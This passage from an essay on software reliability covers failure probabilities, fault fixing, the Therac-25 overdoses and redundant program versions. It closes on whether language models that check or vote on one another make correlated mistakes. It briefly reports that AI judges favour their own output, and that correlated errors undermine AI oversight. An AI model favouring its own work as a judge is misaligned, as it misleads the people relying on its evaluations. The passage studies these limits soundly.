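A network that misses all 12 images of certain signs together can therefore make the system miss up to 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit. The system can miss even more signs if the network misses exactly 7 images of each, because 7 misses are enough to lose a sign and the same total number of misses is spread over more signs. Both patterns are artificial, but the more plausible pattern in the second row also breaks the limit. It would be hard to notice in tests on single images, since the two hopeless signs raise the share of missed images by less than 0.02 percentage points.

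Pai admits that the images form a correlated series and that the condition of independence "is not met", but he still uses the calculation to set requirements. He argues that the best possible network is always right and the worst is always wrong, so random behaviour lies between the two. Requirements derived from random behaviour meet the limit by construction, and any systematic behaviour that meets those requirements will also meet the limit. He concludes that random behaviour is a sound basis for the requirements because they represent the worst tolerable case.

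The conclusion does not follow, because a network that fails on every image of one sign in ten also lies between always right and always wrong. That network meets the requirement for single images but exceeds the limit for signs by a factor of 500. Meeting the requirements for single images ensures that a network stays within the limit for signs only if the misses are independent, and Pai has already said they are not.

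His rule for verification largely repairs this. Developers may assume independence when setting the requirements but not when checking them, so testers must run the system on realistic sequences of correlated images. They must check it against all the requirements, including the top-level one, that the system should miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. A system with correlated misses would fail that check if the testers tried enough signs. The binomial calculation is then a design target, and the safety claim rests on tests of whole approaches to a sign.

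The danger is that developers stop earlier. Several of Pai's requirements concern single images, such as a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing, and are much easier to check. He calculates that estimating this rate closely enough takes at least 26,393 independent images. A team that collected that many images in runs of 12 would have filmed only about 2,200 approaches, in which a system exactly at the limit would be expected to miss less than one sign. The team could therefore have a lot of data and still know very little about the probability that matters.

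### When the inputs drift

Even a careful estimate of p goes out of date if the inputs change. Pai responds by describing the expected inputs carefully and asking how long that description will hold. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) lets the estimate change while the system is running.

In a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles, a neural network reads speed limit signs. A monitor compares each incoming image with the training images and flags it if the difference is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in sampling. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle in front and the quality of the sensors to estimate how safe the situation is. When the images look too unfamiliar, the vehicle switches to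 a simpler form of cruise control.

This is a sensible response to the problem of the new customers, because the estimated probability of failure rises as the inputs move away from the old profile. But the monitor flags unfamiliar images, and the neural network may read some of those correctly. The network may also misread a sign that closely resembles its training images, and the monitor would not flag that error. The team has tried the method only in simulation.

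### From runway signs to language models

Language models stretch the input-based view further, because they do many kinds of work for many kinds of people. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a specified number of future tasks without a failure, under a given operational profile. If the tasks are independent draws from that profile and each fails with probability p, the reliability over n tasks is

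R(n) = (1 − p)^n.

For small p this is close to exp(−pn), the same curve as for the smoke alarms, with tasks in place of hours.

The formula for p needs a small change for language models. Their output is usually partly random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Each input x therefore has its own chance of failure, f(x), and p becomes the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all inputs. If a model always failed on the same requests and succeeded on the rest, f(x) would be 0 or 1 for every input.

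The team tested four models on public sets of questions, two in programming and two in reading comprehension. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 90.9% of the yes-or-no questions about short passages correctly but only 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions from high school reading tests. When the team changed the assumed mix of the two reading tasks, the model's estimated reliability changed with it. The effect is easy to reproduce from the raw scores:

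| Share of high school questions | GPT-4o, next task succeeds | GPT-4o, next ten all succeed | Claude Sonnet 4.5, next task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% |

The two models are nearly equal on one mix of tasks and far apart on the other, so GPT-4o's reliability at reading has no single value until someone specifies what it will read. GPT-4o's low score is somewhat suspect, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 82.0% on the same high school questions. Part of the gap may come from how GPT-4o laid out its answers or how the team marked them. Even so, reliability would depend on the mix of tasks for any two unequal scores.

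None of these profiles comes from real use. By default, the team weighted each kind of task by the number of questions in its dataset, so reading tasks get 85% of the weight and programming tasks get 15%. The results apply to an imaginary user who asks questions in proportion to the sizes of four public datasets. The team says this weighting is a stand-in and would not suit a real deployment. It also reports ranges instead of single figures, to allow for different reasonable assumptions before testing, but a range based on the wrong profile can still exclude the true reliability.

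### What counts as a test, and as a failure

Independence between tasks is also harder to arrange for AI models than for a nuclear protection system. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues started a new session for every task so that nothing from one could affect the next. Their method does not cover *agents*, models that work through long tasks using tools and a memory, because an early step changes the conditions for later ones.

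Even fresh sessions do not guarantee independent evidence. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to systems made of several models. The team asked three models to extract official hazard statements, such as flammability warnings, from the web pages for nine chemical substances. Each model read each page ten times, which gave 267 usable results after technical errors. But there were only nine different pages, so the team places the true amount of evidence somewhere between 9 and 267 tests.

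GPT-5-mini, the most accurate of the three models, never made a mistake. The upper end of the team's estimate for its probability of failure was 3.6% when they counted every run as an independent test, but 33.5% when they counted each substance once. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed seven times, always on the same substance. Reading one page ten times adds little evidence about other pages, just as photographing one runway sign twelve times adds little about other signs.

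The testers also need a definition of failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that a language model has no specification, so researchers usually count factual errors or disagreement with human experts as failures. For programming tasks, the choice of definition can make little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 47.1% on basic programming when the team counted only the first attempt at each task, and 49.4% when they counted a task as a success if any of three attempts passed the tests.

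Other tasks have no such test. Zhao gives the example of an email whose tone may suit one user and not another. Human raters disagree about such cases, and AI models used as judges tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to their own output. A developer can therefore change a model's measured reliability just by changing the judge.

A refusal raises the same difficulty. A model that declines a hard question fails a user who wanted an answer, but may protect a user who would have believed a wrong one. Zhao cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues that models trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Whether that makes them more reliable depends on how many points the scoring deducts for a refusal.

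### An open-ended operational profile

An airport authority could, in principle, photograph every No Entry sign in every kind of weather, but nobody can collect every input that a general-purpose language model might receive. According to Zhao, the model's operational profile would have to include users' aims, languages and expertise, their previous conversations and the documents they supply. Companies can learn some of this from their records, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on how people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive data available. However, such records may contain few examples of rare but important tasks, privacy rules limit what researchers can collect, and users report only some of the failures they notice.

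Reliability averaged over all users may not describe what any of them experiences very well. Most people might use a model for letters and recipes while a few use it to check drug doses. The letters and recipes would dominate the average, so overall reliability could be very high even if reliability were terrible for the people checking doses.

Describing the tasks is not enough either, because people phrase the same task differently. A calculator can ignore the spaces in a sum, but a language model isn't guaranteed to give the same answer when only the format of a prompt changes. Zhao reports that when Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of their prompts to LLaMA-2-13B, a fairly small model from 2023, its accuracy changed by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models may well be steadier. But the researchers chose the formats they tested, and estimating reliability would also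 require knowing how often users write in each one.

Someone can also change the profile deliberately. In the earlier example, the program failed on one input in a million. An attacker who discovers that input will send it every time, which raises p from 0.000001 to 1 for as long as the attack lasts. Zhao accepts that the method does not cover attackers, who choose their inputs in response to the system's defences, and recommends reasoning about the worst case instead.

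Khlaaf's scepticism about numbers is most convincing here. She argues that the risks of general-purpose models cannot feasibly be evaluated unless someone defines the conditions in which people will use them, because there are too many possible applications. She proposes defining an *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. Zhao, on the opposite side of the dispute, similarly proposes giving up on the reliability of a model in general and assessing a particular service for particular users. The remaining difference is that an operational design domain sets out which conditions the system may meet, while an operational profile must also include how often each occurs.

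Zhao's example is an assistant that answers customers' questions about disputed bills. It can recommend passing a case to a human but cannot change anyone's account. Each test is a whole conversation, and a serious failure might be giving wrong advice about a bill or disclosing private details. The company will accept the assistant only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. Suppose the tests estimate the failure rate at 1.8%, with an upper confidence bound of 2.9%. Because the bound is above 2.5%, the company should not accept the assistant on this evidence, although the true rate may well be below 2.5%. If the company later changes the model, the instructions or the documents the assistant consults, it may have to assess the service again.

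For language models, the input-based approach currently seems largely limited to narrow services like this one. The numbers are invented, and Zhao acknowledges that nobody has validated the full method against failures in actual use. The published work also comes from a small group of researchers. Zhao is a co-author of the 2025 framework, and Tunctürk and colleagues build on it. A convincing test would estimate p for a real service before launch and compare it with the failures counted over the following months.

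## How much safety does finding and fixing faults one at a time buy?

Unlike wear, a design fault can be permanently corrected. A developer might therefore release a system, fix each fault after it causes a failure, and continue until the system is safe. How well this works depends on how many faults remain, how rarely each one causes a failure, and how much harm the first failure does.

### One common fault and a thousand rare ones

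Suppose a program has one fault that strikes in 1 use out of 100, and a thousand others that each strike in 1 use out of a million. If no two faults strike in the same use, the program fails in a fraction

0.01 + 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.011

of its uses, or 11,000 times per million. The common fault will probably cause the first failure, and fixing it cuts the failure rate elevenfold. The next fix removes one failure per million uses, which is a thousandth of what is left. The developers need 500 fixes of this kind to halve the rate again.

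| Faults fixed | Failures per million uses | Average wait for the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,000 | 91 uses |
| The common one | 1,000 | 1,000 uses |
| The common one and 500 rare ones | 500 | 2,000 uses |
| All but ten rare ones | 10 | 100,000 uses |
| All but one rare one | 1 | 1,000,000 uses |

If the developers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, they need about 7.5 million uses on average to find them all, and finding the last ten takes 2.9 million of those. Along the way there are 1,001 failures, one for each fault. This works well for a popular phone app, because its users might supply 7.5 million uses in a day and a failure only means restarting the app. A hospital machine that treats 10,000 people a year would take 750 years to reach that many uses, and any of the 1,001 failures might injure someone.

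Edward Adams of IBM found a less extreme version of this pattern in real software. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), he estimated how often each known fault in nine IBM products would cause a failure for a single user. The first two columns below give his estimates for one product. The third follows from them, since a fault's share of the failures is proportional to how often it causes one.

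| Average running time before the fault strikes | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 13% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 10% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 2% |
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 1% |

Fixing the most troublesome 2% of the faults would prevent about two-thirds of the failures, while fixing the rarest 63% would prevent 2% to 3%. The other eight products had similar distributions.

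These figures count failures without regard to how much harm they did. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use hardly matters to someone running a payroll program. But if 10,000 copies are running, it will cause a failure somewhere about every six months, and in a different kind of system each failure could kill someone.

Developers also can't tell how many faults remain, and the number already found is a poor guide. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* compared the faults that testers found before a release with those that appeared in the following year of use. The modules with the most faults before release were among those with the fewest afterwards, and vice versa. Perhaps the testers had worked hardest on some modules and left faults undiscovered in the others.

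### What a clean test record shows

Testing can find some faults before users do. It can also provide evidence that few failures remain, but the testing required grows quickly as the reliability target gets stricter.

Suppose a program fails each test with probability p. The tests are independent and drawn from the operational profile, and the program passes all n of them. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

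(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3.0, or

p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is often manageable. By the same rule, to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they need three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running around the clock, they would still need 34 years. Strictly speaking, any fix during that time restarts the count, because the fixed program is a different one.

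Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission, a realistic target for aircraft. A system that just met this target would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one unit would wait over a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 units, they would wait 114 years.

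The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same for every input. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli point out that testing is even harder if this chance changes during the mission, because testers must estimate it separately for each stage. Butler and Finelli also treat the software as a black box, ignoring anything an engineer might learn by reading the code.

They found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could in theory reach the same target in about 16 months. This doesn't help with flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs every second. The exception helps explain why the input-based approach suits protection systems that rarely have to act.

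Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), although they are defenders of giving software a probability of failure. They asked what someone should believe after watching a system run for T hours without failing. Assume that it has a constant failure rate λ, and that the observer starts with no opinion about λ, treating all values as equally likely. After the T hours, the observer's beliefs about λ have the density T·exp(−λT). The chance that the system survives another t hours is then

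∫ exp(−λt) × T·exp(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t), integrated over all λ from 0 upwards.

When t equals T, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure, and we would need to observe a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of lasting another billion.

An observer who already had strong grounds for trusting the system could claim more, but most of the confidence would come from those grounds rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, including the quality of the development process and experience with similar programs, and thought none of it came close to justifying such extreme claims. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later described the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically as "relatively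 modest".

Testing can still be useful for less demanding targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worries that because standards are unlikely to require such measurements, developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His argument is compatible with Butler and Finelli's, which concerns systems that must almost never fail.

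### Can past fixes predict future ones?

Restarting the count after every fix seems wasteful. If a program runs for one hour before its first failure, ten more before its second, and a hundred more before its third, it is presumably improving. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to these times between failures to predict how reliable the program is after the latest fix, without a new round of tests.

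The prediction depends on what the model assumes about fixes. One of the earliest models, published by Jelinski and Moranda in 1972, assumes that every fix completely removes one fault and adds none. It also assumes that all faults cause failures equally often, so each fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount. That assumption would be badly wrong for the program with one common fault and a thousand rare ones. In later models, early fixes lower the failure rate more, because common faults tend to show up first, and some models allow for fixes that make the program worse.

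Butler and Finelli tried the approach on six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In the program they describe in most detail, the chance of failure per input fell as follows:

| Faults removed | Chance of failure per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

In the fitted curve, each fix removes about 76% of the remaining failures. The flight system's target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input at ten inputs per second. On this curve, the program would meet that target after 23 fixes.

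Finding the last of the twenty-three faults alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the faults left by then are so rare. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The curve also overstates the recent rate of improvement. Most of the improvement came from the second and third fixes, and each of the last three removed, on average, only about a third of the remaining failures. At that pace the program would need about 65 more fixes to meet its target. Even a better-fitting curve would not make the method practical. The last fault fixed before the program meets its target must cause failures at a rate not far above the target, so waiting for it to appear takes nearly as long as testing for the target directly.

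### Fixes that add faults

A programmer who changes code can make a new mistake. Let r be the chance per use that the old fault strikes, q the chance that the fix introduces a new fault, and s the chance per use that the new one strikes. On average, the fix reduces failures only if

r > q × s.

Suppose one fix in a hundred introduces a fault that strikes once in a thousand uses. The expected damage from each fix, q × s, is then one failure in 100,000 uses. Fixing the fault that struck once in 100 uses is still clearly worthwhile, because it prevents a thousand times as many failures as it is expected to cause. But fixing one of the one-in-a-million faults is expected to cause ten times as many failures as it prevents.

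Adams concluded from the same reasoning that customers should install fixes in advance for the few faults that often cause failures, most of which are found early in a product's life. For most faults found later, he thought a typical customer would do better to install the fix only after running into the problem.

Developers can make a fix more likely to help by repeating their old tests after each change, which catches many of the new faults that would cause frequent failures. The advice to wait also makes sense only if the customer can tolerate the problem. If the rare failure would kill someone, the fix may be worthwhile even if it causes more minor failures. Still, changes accounted for 21% of the incidents in the Health and Safety Executive's study, though not all of those changes were fixes.

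### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files, but they had little information about how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed the software.

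The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter that evened out the X-rays absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. If the beam came on at X-ray strength without the target and filter in place, it could deliver a lethal dose in under a second.

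An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained. It gave "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion without justifying the number. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant hours of use. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred in those hours, the 3/n rule would have supported only a claim of less than one dangerous failure per 900 hours.

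| Accident | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Blamed a switch and changed how the machine sensed the turntable's position |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Could not reproduce the problem and suggested an electrical fault |
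| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Reproduced the overdose and began to correct the data entry software |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Corrected another software fault and, during 1987, added hardware safeguards |

AECL never reproduced the accident at Hamilton. It suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position, so it redesigned the signals to tolerate an error in any one switch. It then claimed the change had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably in the software, since the accident closely resembled the later one at Yakima. If so, AECL had fixed a genuine weakness but left the fault that hurt the patient.

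The claim also did harm. A patient at Yakima developed unexplained burns three months after the new switches were installed. AECL's figure was part of the reason the hospital's physicist did not believe she had received an overdose.

The Tyler accidents came from a race condition. Both times the operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake, and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming mistake made the software stop checking for changes after it had set the first magnet. A correction during the remaining seconds moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam at X-ray strength. The screen then showed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals didn't explain, and a dose reading that was much too low. The first time, the operator pressed a key to continue, as she normally did when the machine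 paused, and the beam hit the patient again as he tried to get off the table. Both patients died.

The clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years before the first of these accidents. By the 3/n rule, that record could not rule out a risk of 1 in 170 per patient. The risk had probably grown, because the fault occurred only when someone edited quickly, and the operator had become faster with practice. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had to practise typing before he could reproduce the malfunction reliably. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered.

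AECL first told users to disable the key that moved the cursor back up the screen. This might have prevented a third accident of the same kind, but it did not fix the fault behind the second overdose at Yakima. The software added 1 to a stored number each time it ran a set-up check, and skipped the turntable check when that number was zero. The number occupied a single byte, which cannot hold more than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position. AECL corrected this by making the software store a fixed non-zero number instead of adding 1.

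Each software correction was small and, as far as anyone knows, worked. But the Therac-25 could still harm patients through any fault that nobody had found. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had the same data entry fault, but it also had protective circuits that the Therac-25 lacked. These circuits kept patients safe from the fault even though the designers did not know about it. It came to light because a teaching centre in Chicago kept blowing fuses whenever new students used its Therac-20. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and each time the circuits stopped the beam.

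Leveson and Turner conclude that complex software will almost always misbehave under some conditions, and that "there will always be another bug". AECL investigated slowly and denied problems it should have looked into, so the case is stronger evidence against fixing faults badly than against fixing them one at a time. A more careful company might have found the race condition after the first accident at Tyler, but it could not have counted on also finding the counter fault, which had a separate cause. Hardware safeguards have also become a less dependable remedy. Thirty years later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that where manufacturers still fit them, software often controls them.

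### When learning from accidents works

Engineers call the cycle of accident, investigation and correction *fly-fix-fly*. Leveson, one of its best-known critics, accepts in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) that it has worked very well in some industries. Her examples are commercial aviation and nuclear power, where basic designs change extremely slowly. A lesson from one airliner still applies to the next, so corrections accumulate over decades in designs, standards and regulations.

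Leveson's explanation implies that a design must stay stable long enough for its rare faults to appear. She reports that when airliners were given electronic controls and computerised cockpits, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of mistakes. Many products now change too quickly for much experience to accumulate. Leveson estimates that a basic technical discovery once took thirty years to become a commercial product, whereas new technologies now reach the market in two or three years and may be obsolete in five.

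The society or company that hopes to learn from failures must also be able to survive them. The American Atlas F missiles did not meet this condition. Four of the 71 missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet entering service. In one case, engineers had designed the silo's lift to raise a fuelled missile for launch but had not considered that crews would need to lower one they had not fired. The missile fell the last five feet and destroyed the silo. The investigations found so many other problems that correcting them would have cost too much, so the Air Force retired the whole system. The Department of Defense concluded that waiting for accidents was too expensive in general and unacceptable where nuclear weapons were involved.

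Finally, investigators must be able to see what went wrong. Ariane 5's investigators recovered the navigation units with their memory intact. At Marietta, the hospital had disabled the printout that would have recorded the patient's treatment. At Tyler, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged on the day of the first accident, and the intercom was broken. Until 1990, American law did not require hospitals to report such injuries to the manufacturer. A government study that Leveson and Turner cite found that the regulator knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. AECL told the physicist at Tyler that it knew of no other overdoses, although it knew about Hamilton.

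Even a long and well-documented record covers only the failures that have already happened. In 1999 a Titan rocket left an American military satellite called Milstar in a useless orbit. The programme's risk analysis had covered only problems from earlier launches, so it rated the preparation of the software's numerical constants as low risk. A mistake in those constants contributed to the loss, which cost more than $1.2 billion.

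## Does redundancy protect against a design flaw?

The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped a software fault that its designers did not know about. Engineers often seek the same kind of protection through *redundancy*, having more than one part do the same job. Redundancy works well against wear, but it helps against design flaws only if the parts have different flaws.

Suppose an aircraft carries three computers, and a device called a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. If wear gives each computer a chance p of being out of action on a flight, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two are out is

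3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If three computers each fail independently with probability p = 0.001 and a voter takes the majority output, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single computer. But if all three run the same program, the voter cannot catch a flaw in it, just as the spare navigation unit could not save Ariane 5.

### Separately written versions

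In the 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his colleague Chen proposed *N-version programming* as a remedy for design flaws. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a voter compares the programs' outputs. If the versions failed independently, three of them would protect against design flaws as well as three computers protect against wear.

By the mid-1980s, some systems relied on a version of this idea. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways turned signals around Gothenburg red if two programs disagreed. Some advocates also hoped to save money on testing, and one suggested companies could buy the different versions by mail order from hobbyists.

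In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

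The versions were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. To see how many joint failures to expect, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the measured failure rates of the versions. If they fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

If the versions failed independently, the chance that two or more would fail on the same input would be 1 − P₀ − P₁, or about 126 in a million, where P₀ is the chance that none fail and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. In the experiment, two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

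The independence assumption underestimates failures shared by three or more versions even more severely. By the same calculation, these should occur about once in two million inputs. They occurred 704 times in one million, and on two inputs eight versions failed.

Many of the shared faults were subtle mathematical mistakes. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. If the two had failed independently, the chance of even one joint failure would have been less than 1%.

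Similar training does not seem to explain the result, since all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Compilers and tests may also be better at catching one programmer's slip than a misconception that many people share, so more of the shared faults remain.

### The critics

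Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph said the experiment had not followed proper N-version practice. They thought the programs were too small, the 200 tests were too few, and a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which teams wrote a flight control program in six languages and rarely produced identical faults.

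In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the students had already tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that these programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. The flight control study did not test for independence. It counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA experiment with 20 versions, in which Kelly was one of the researchers, did test for independence and also rejected it.

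This part of the reply is convincing. The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code don't represent industry well, but the critics' own experiments had the same weakness.

Joseph objected that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar mistakes, because otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. They are right about reliability, but safety depends on what happens when the versions disagree. A disagreement on the Gothenburg railway causes a delay, but on an aircraft that needs the answer to stay in the air, no answer may be as bad as a wrong one.

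### Why isolated programmers make the same mistakes

NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee modeled how separately written programs fail on the same input in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagine a large population of programmers who might write the program, and define θ(x) as the share whose programs would fail on input x. θ(x) therefore measures how difficult the input is.

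Now choose two of these programmers at random. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile, one program fails with probability E[θ], and both fail with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction from independence. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is positive unless all the inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Programmers who never speak to each other will therefore almost always produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

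In each row of the table below, a single version fails on 1 input in 1,000. Only the spread of the difficulty changes.

| Where the versions fail | Two versions both fail, per million inputs | Majority of three fails, per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| On every input, 1 time in 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| On 1% of inputs, 1 time in 10 | 100 | 280 |
| On 1 input in 600, 6 times in 10 | 600 | 1,080 |
| On 1 input in 1,000, every time | 1,000 | 1,000 |

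In the second row, joint failures are a hundred times as common as they would be if the two versions failed independently, even though nine in ten programmers handle the difficult inputs correctly. The correlation between the two versions' failures is only about 0.1, but when failures are rare, even a weak correlation can account for nearly all the joint failures.

The third row shows that voting can make a system worse. If most programmers get an input wrong, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than one programmer chosen at random, and adding versions makes a wrong result even more likely. The last row describes identical copies, or teams that all make the same mistake.

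Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which a single version of a program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programmers' versions to fail. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

### What diversity still buys

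Different versions can still be much better than copies. Knight and Leveson give failure rates from three experiments, shown here per million inputs:

| Experiment | One version | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 | 40 |
| NASA | 6,000 | 200 |
| Kelly | 270,000 | 200,000 |

In their own experiment, voting removed about 94% of the failures, cutting them from 700 per million to 40. If the versions had failed independently, about 1 per million would have remained, but the reduction is still worth having. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later similarly concluded that versions can bring useful gains without being independent. Voting helped much less in Kelly's experiment, perhaps because the test inputs were chosen to be difficult.

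Deliberate differences between the teams may help more than isolation alone. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the NASA model to teams that use different development methods, and finds that this lowers the chance of joint failure. If one method leads to failures on a certain 1% of inputs and the other on a different 1%, the two versions never fail together, whereas versions that failed independently sometimes would. It is hard to find two methods with such different weaknesses.

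Separate versions offer little protection against a bad specification. If three teams had programmed Mars Polar Lander from the specification that left out the 40-metre rule, all three could easily have made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to correct, so their results may overstate how much separate versions help.

Leveson also objects that redundancy adds complexity. Knight and Leveson note that even in hardware, the extra components can make a system less reliable. With software, someone has to design the voter, decide how closely the outputs must match, and keep the versions in step. In the UCLA flight control experiment, a failed version could recover by copying its internal state from the others. Some versions had additional variables that the recovery process did not correct, which caused a disagreement. The researchers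 then proposed a rule against such variables. The 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, to make the versions easier to compare. Both measures made the versions more alike, which reduces the protection that different versions are supposed to provide.

Testers also can't easily show that the versions are independent enough for an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at extreme levels of reliability. Checking that two versions fail together only once in a billion hours takes about as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

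### Do language models make the same mistakes?

AI developers often use one language model to check another, or take a majority vote among several. Even models from rival companies are often trained on overlapping data in similar ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM.

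| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the team accounted for company and architecture.

Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also partly explain why more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

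Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

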